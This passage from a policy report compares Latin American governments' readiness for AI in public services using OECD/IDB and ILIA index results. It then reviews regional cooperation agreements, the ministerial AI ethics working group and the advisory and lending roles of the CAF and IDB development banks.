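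The countries scored an average of 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the OECD. Colombia came first with 0.74, followed by Uruguay (0.68), Peru and Brazil (both 0.62) and Mexico (0.54). Argentina was sixth with 0.43 and Chile ninth with 0.40. Haiti scored lowest, with 0.01.

This order mostly matches the groups of 2022. The clear exception is Costa Rica, which came fifteenth, behind Bolivia, although the OECD had placed Bolivia two groups lower. Mexico outscored Argentina and Chile even though it was unclear whether its AI strategy still applied. This weakens the case for putting strategies first and suggests that a state can keep much of its digital capacity after a plan has lapsed.

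The detailed results support most of the earlier diagnosis. Almost every country (96%) had an organisation in charge of digital government, but only 26% had a strategy for digital skills in the public service, and 32% had initiatives to attract digital talent. About 70% had no public body responsible for data leadership. About 83% had no inventories of the data their institutions held, so officials planning an AI project might not know what records existed. Only 35% had a dedicated fund for digital projects, and 39% had guidelines for buying digital technology.

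The index results are weaker on infrastructure. In the 2023 sample, 86% of countries had at least one form of digital identity, but only 48% had a system for exchanging data between public institutions, compared with 85% in the OECD, according to Ubaldi's (2024) presentation to the region's digital government network, *2023 OECD/IDB Digital Government Index LAC*. About half of the national public bodies were not connected to such systems. The 2023 sample includes more small and poor countries, which explains part of the difference from the 2022 report, but that report probably also gave too much weight to whether a platform existed and too little to how many agencies used it.

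### Does the region plan more than it executes?

The IDB's reference model for public-sector AI policy says that the region plans more than it executes. The index scores each stage of policy separately, which allows a rough check of this claim. The table gives the share of available points that governments earned for strategy, implementation and monitoring, with the OECD average in brackets.

| Dimension | Strategy | Implementation | Monitoring |
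|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and digital skills | 48% (73%) | 48% (69%) | 24% (53%) |
| Use and sharing of data | 30% (71%) | 38% (65%) | 9% (44%) |
| Shared tools and investment | 33% (70%) | 27% (60%) | 33% (56%) |
| Openness | 48% (71%) | 30% (53%) | 16% (39%) |
| Services built around users | 57% (78%) | 26% (60%) | 30% (55%) |
| Proactive services and AI | 21% (70%) | 22% (53%) | 18% (45%) |

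The IDB's point clearly holds for services built around users, since most countries had a plan to close the digital divide but only 13% showed initiatives to involve users in designing public services. It does not hold for data, where several governments had built exchange systems without a strategy to guide them. The region had done little planning or implementation on AI and proactive services.

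Across the six dimensions, the region averages about 40% for strategy and 32% for implementation, compared with OECD averages of 72% and 60%. In both groups, the implementation score is roughly four-fifths of the strategy score, so the gap between plans and execution is not unique to Latin America. But the region's governments are weaker at both, and they average only 22% for monitoring, which makes them slower to notice when a plan has stalled.

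Only 22% of the countries had a comprehensive strategy for AI in the public sector or had built the subject into a broader policy, which means many had no plan to execute. Execution is therefore not the only problem, and governments cannot just concentrate on delivery and stop writing strategies.

### What a high score can show

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), produced by Chile's AI centre CENIA and the UN commission ECLAC, ranks countries differently. Its 2025 edition sorts 19 countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are pioneers, with Chile first, while Colombia and Argentina are among the adopters. Colombia leads the other index, in which Chile came ninth.

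Both results can be right because ILIA covers a country's whole AI scene, including research, talent and business. Chile can do well on these while its ministries still struggle to exchange records. The OECD/IDB index covers only the foundations of digital government, and its evidence ends in 2022. Chile has improved since then, according to the OECD's 2025 index. ILIA also identifies low investment as a constraint, which better administration alone would not remove. Latin America and the Caribbean attract only about 1% of global investment in AI, although they produce more than 6% of the world's GDP.

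Neither index measures whether AI has improved a public service. Ubaldi told the region's officials that the Digital Government Index does not measure the social, economic or environmental impact of digital government. Under the scoring rules, a government earns points for having a digital strategy and can earn the same number for how often its coordinating committee meets, which the OECD and IDB count as implementation. Regular meetings may be useful, but they do not directly help a citizen waiting for a benefit payment.

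Colombia shows how far documents and practice can diverge. It came first in the index, and its best-known ethics tool is the public register of algorithms described earlier. Yet Ubaldi reported that the region had no open algorithm registers. The Colombian register may not have met the index's definition, or it may have been less complete than its designers intended. Either way, Colombia's high score does not show whether a person affected by an algorithm could have found it in the register.

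A better test would compare a service's waiting times, errors, costs and wrongful refusals before and after the government introduced AI. Few governments in the region collect such evidence for digital projects in general. OECD/IDB found that only 17% of them had carried out cost-benefit analyses of these projects, and only Peru had evaluated the effects of its open data.

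## Regional cooperation and the role of development banks

Governments could close some of the gaps in skills, data and procurement at lower cost if they shared the work. The 2022 OECD/CAF report argued for such cooperation when the region had no joint agreement on AI. Governments have since signed several, most with support from CAF, which now helps organise regional AI policy as well as advising and lending to individual countries.

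### The case for acting together

The OECD argued that a regional agreement lets each country contribute what it does well and rely on its neighbours for the rest. Governments could share specialists and knowledge, run joint projects, and save money by buying digital systems together. European Union members had signed a joint declaration on AI in 2018, and the Nordic and Baltic governments had one too. The African Union and a group of Arab states were working on common strategies.

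Latin America did have a forum for digital government in general, the GEALC Network, which has brought together the heads of the region's digital agencies since 2003 to exchange experts, training and technical solutions. The network also hosted the final of a regional hackathon on using AI in public services. Uruguay's digital agency had started the hackathon, and Chile, the Dominican Republic, Panama, Paraguay and Peru joined, each sending a national winner. This showed that officials could organise a competition across borders, although a hackathon doesn't commit anyone to running a service afterwards.

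The OECD's argument about scale applies especially to small administrations, though the OECD did not discuss them separately. Barbados needs much the same expertise as Brazil to write a contract for an AI system or a method for auditing one, but it has far fewer officials to do it. Governments can easily share contract clauses, test methods and training courses, but data are harder to share because each government has its own records and privacy rules. A small government would still need someone able to adapt what it borrowed, which is the problem Santiso identified with outside expertise in general.

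Santiso does not appear to have published a developed argument about regional cooperation on AI or what development banks should do. The partnerships he recommends in his signed essay are mainly between governments and outsiders such as start-ups. The programme of the IDB's *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a meeting in Costa Rica apparently held in 2025, lists him as a speaker on the global picture and Juan David Gutiérrez as a speaker on the region. So he took part in the regional debate, but the case for cooperation described here is the OECD's.

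### What the banks do

Development banks contribute in several ways, and the cheapest is research. The IDB and the OECD produced a toolkit that follows an AI system from planning, through data collection and model building, to deployment and monitoring. It describes common problems at each stage and practical ways to detect and reduce them. CAF has a guide to designing AI policy. Any ministry whose staff have the time and knowledge can use this material. Benchmarks like the OECD/IDB index have limits, but they put some pressure on countries by comparing them with one another.

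Technical assistance supplies some of the missing expertise. One IDB project aims to improve countries' capacity to benefit from AI, with governance and data among its pillars. The IDB's division for innovation in services to citizens, which Santiso led before he joined CAF, is in charge of the project's spending. CAF and UNESCO help governments design AI institutions and assess how ready they are to apply UNESCO's ethics standard. An adviser can help a ministry write a policy or set up a trial in a few months, but the ministry then has to continue the work with its own staff and budget, and many plans in the region have failed at this stage.

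Loans involve much larger sums. CAF plans to put more than $12 billion over five years into projects with significant digital components, according to News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026). The figure covers digital transformation in general, so it is a poor guide to how much CAF will lend for AI. Borrowing on this scale can pay for networks and data systems that an agency's ordinary IT budget could not cover. The government still has to repay the loan and pay to maintain what it built.

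Both banks also support start-ups. CAF backed the GovTech Leaders Alliance, and the IDB has a venture capital arm, IDB Lab, which the IDB says took part in the Costa Rica dialogue. Such support may help a young company develop a product and meet its first public client, but it does much less to fix slow purchasing rules.

Finally, the banks bring officials together. At the Costa Rica meeting, the IDB reserved some sessions for country delegations, and the OECD used a workshop there to gather ideas for an AI policy toolkit. CAF has gone further by helping to organise and pay for meetings of ministers. At these meetings, ministers can agree on common priorities and officials with similar problems can make contact, but the ministers cannot bind their parliaments or finance ministries.

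### The council that became a working group

The idea of a regional AI body predates the ministerial meetings. In May 2022, CAF and UNESCO signed a letter of intent to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments. The council was to develop methods, guidelines and training for applying UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding global standard from 2021. CAF's announcement quotes its president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, but does not mention Santiso.

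Ministers and senior officials took up the idea at a summit in Santiago on 23–24 October 2023, which Chile hosted with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), they approved a Working Group to work towards an intergovernmental AI council, chose Chile to lead it, and asked Chile to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. They also agreed to start examining whether they needed new laws, and favoured sharing computing capacity. The declaration acknowledges CAF's earlier work on national AI policies, but it is not Santiso's achievement, because he was already at the OECD.

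Seventeen countries attended the next ministerial meeting, in Colombia in August 2024. In their *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), they praised the Working Group and promised to exchange good practice on subjects such as computing, education and AI in the public sector. The OECD's summary of the agreement, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026), lists no council among its commitments. Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking international organisations because some of them do not represent every country in the region.

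The October 2024 summit in Montevideo gave the Working Group more to do. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), governments made it a permanent forum, transferred its leadership from Chile to Uruguay and thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to serve as its technical secretary. They also approved a *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). It lists 11 products, nearly all due within 12 months, including:

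- a method for designing AI rules and supervising compliance with them
- workshops on AI for government leaders
- a study of racism and discrimination in AI used for public security
- a study of how much high-performance computing the region needs.

Neither document mentions a regional council.

The summits were supposed to be annual, and CAF expected the next one in 2025, but it took place in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026. According to the OECD's summary, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), governments there confirmed the Working Group as a permanent coordinating body that monitors a new roadmap for 2026–2027. They again promised to meet every year.

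The intergovernmental council does not appear to exist in 2026. The Working Group does some of what CAF and UNESCO wanted the council to do, since it coordinates governments and monitors shared projects. Nothing in these agreements lets the group impose obligations on a government, and it depends on UNESCO and CAF for technical and financial support.

It is hard to tell how much the first roadmap achieved. The governments credited it with progress on regional instruments, but that is their own assessment and does not show how many of the 11 products they finished. They described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation, but many of its commitments are similar to those in the first. For example, they promised a working subgroup on AI and disinformation in 2024 and a regional group of specialists on the same subject in 2026. The specialists are to have a playbook for responding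 quickly to incidents, which would be more practical than another study. The new roadmap also includes a regional standard for data infrastructure.

In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Gisselle Burbano, UNESCO's head of AI ethics for Latin America, says she would judge the result by how many countries turn the commitments into public policies that improve AI governance, not by how many documents the process produces. That is a demanding test, since the process has mostly produced documents so far. Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor in Uruguay, told the outlet that regional agreements are fundamental but criticized this one for leaving out the word "sovereignty".

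### More agreements, and who stays out

Sovereignty was also a main theme of the Ibero-American AI alliance that ministers agreed on in Madrid in early November 2026. The alliance is also open to Spain and Portugal. Notimerica's *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes three areas of work. Countries would share data through a federated system in which each decides what to release and on what terms. They would cooperate on language models for Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, building on projects such as Chile's LATAM GPT and Brazil's SoberanIA. They would also match researchers and agencies that need computing power with existing capacity, without building new regional infrastructure.

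These aims are more concrete than most in the ethics declarations, and members are expected to contribute money or resources in kind. Twenty countries launched the alliance with voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). That might pay for a small office and some shared datasets, but it would cover little of the cost of training large models.

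Argentina and Paraguay did not take part, although both had signed the Cartagena declaration two years earlier. Martin reports in *Alianzas en IA, emergencias y educación* that Argentina was also among the delegations that entered reservations at the leaders' summit that followed. Agreeing to exchange good practices is easier than joining an organisation that expects contributions. Governments' views on AI also change with elections, as Chile's move away from a European-style law shows, so a regional body would need to survive the departure of some of its founders.

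24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) reports that governments meeting in São Paulo approved another regional plan on 2 December 2026. The plan, eLAC2028, is a digital and AI agenda with 36 objectives, and the UN commission ECLAC coordinates it. Marco Llinás, a division head at ECLAC, wants Latin America to speak "with one voice" on AI in international forums despite its ideological differences. He also sees room for shared computing networks.

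The Santo Domingo roadmap brings the total to three regional AI programmes in about six months. Their members and purposes differ, and some overlap is harmless. But all three deal with infrastructure, and a small digital agency might have to send the same two or three people to every meeting. ECLAC also presented a study of high-performance computing in São Paulo, a subject the Working Group had promised to study in 2024. The governments have repeatedly said they want to avoid duplication, but they have not given any one body the authority to prevent it.

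### What a regional body could usefully do

CAF and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) examined the lack of follow-through at a dialogue in Montevideo on 26–28 November 2025. The 35 participants came from nine countries and included officials, legislators, academics, company representatives and members of civil society groups. According to the resulting UNDP and CAF report, *Los retos de la gobernanza digital en América Latina y el Caribe*, they found that the region had plenty of strategies, roadmaps and declarations but few workable rules and too little capacity to apply them. One participant compared advanced regulation without enforcement to a Ferrari on a cobbled street. The report is not an official position of either organisation.

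For regional cooperation, they preferred common non-binding frameworks and compatible technical standards to formal treaties, which they thought would be hard to negotiate and comply with. But elsewhere the report calls for moving from discussion forums to institutional arrangements that are meant to be binding. These positions seem to conflict, but technical standards may reconcile them. A government can ignore a shared data format at first, but the format becomes hard to abandon once its agencies use it to exchange records with other countries. The ministers in Madrid took a small step in this direction when they endorsed voluntary standards for data protection, digital identity and compatible government systems.

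That would not satisfy everyone who wants binding commitments, because a data format does not give citizens a right of appeal. Thirty civil society and academic organisations contributed to a position paper that Globethics (2026), an ethics organisation, prepared around the Santo Domingo summit. Its points of reference include the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which binds the states that ratify it. A treaty makes it harder for a new government to drop a commitment quietly, but it still relies on national authorities to investigate and enforce, so it would help least where those authorities are weakest.

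The IDB paper *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* starts from national differences. It divides regulatory choices into what to regulate, how to regulate it and who is covered, and describes a three-way tension between protecting rights, encouraging innovation and keeping sovereignty. It favours rules proportionate to each country's circumstances over a uniform model, and sees a role for the bank in helping governments design them. This approach is realistic about how much the countries differ. But if the IDB advises each country separately, the regional market could remain fragmented, which the paper identifies as a problem.

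Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato di Tella University in Argentina who also spoke at the Costa Rica dialogue, puts more emphasis on regional cooperation. Digital Watch's *AI regulation offers development opportunity for Latin America* summarises his commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. He considers the region's regulatory efforts slow and fragmented, and argues that acting early and together could produce rules that protect rights while leaving room for innovation. He has proposed a governance network modelled on the Pan American Health Organization.

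That model is more ambitious than the Working Group. The health organisation has permanent staff and member dues, and it buys vaccines for many countries at once, so small states get prices they could not negotiate alone. An AI network with similar powers could negotiate contracts and employ shared auditors for several governments. This would serve the OECD's aim of saving money through scale much better than another declaration.

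The comparison with vaccines is limited because an AI system that performs well on one country's welfare records may make serious errors on another's, whereas a vaccine works in much the same way in Paraguay and Panama. A shared auditor could test for this, but only if each government gave it access to local data. Governments would also have to pay for the network every year, and their contributions to the Madrid alliance are voluntary. Buying a few common tools together might be a better place to start than creating a full regional agency.

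### Lenders as advisers

The banks' influence raises another difficulty. CAF advises governments on AI policy, helps finance the ministerial summits and serves with UNESCO as technical secretary of the Working Group. In the Montevideo declaration, ministers praised CAF's policy guide and thanked the bank for its support. CAF also plans to lend billions for digital projects, so it has an interest in governments deciding that they need more digital investment, though none of this shows that its advice is bad.

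A development bank also has a limited financial incentive to make sure a project succeeds, because a national government that borrows normally owes the money either way. The bank may care a great deal about the outcome, but it can be repaid in full for an AI system that nobody uses. CAF may also find it hard to criticize governments when it needs to, because they are its shareholders as well as its clients.

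However, there is a good argument for combining the roles of adviser and lender. A ministry can ignore an adviser with no money, but a lender can refuse to fund a project until the ministry has usable data, trained staff and a maintenance budget. The Montevideo dialogue recommended such checks before any investment in technology, along with measures of impact that others can verify. CAF could make both a condition of its digital loans and publish the results. Outsiders could then compare what the bank advised with what the project delivered. Ministries would also have a financial reason to do the preparatory work, which no declaration has given them.
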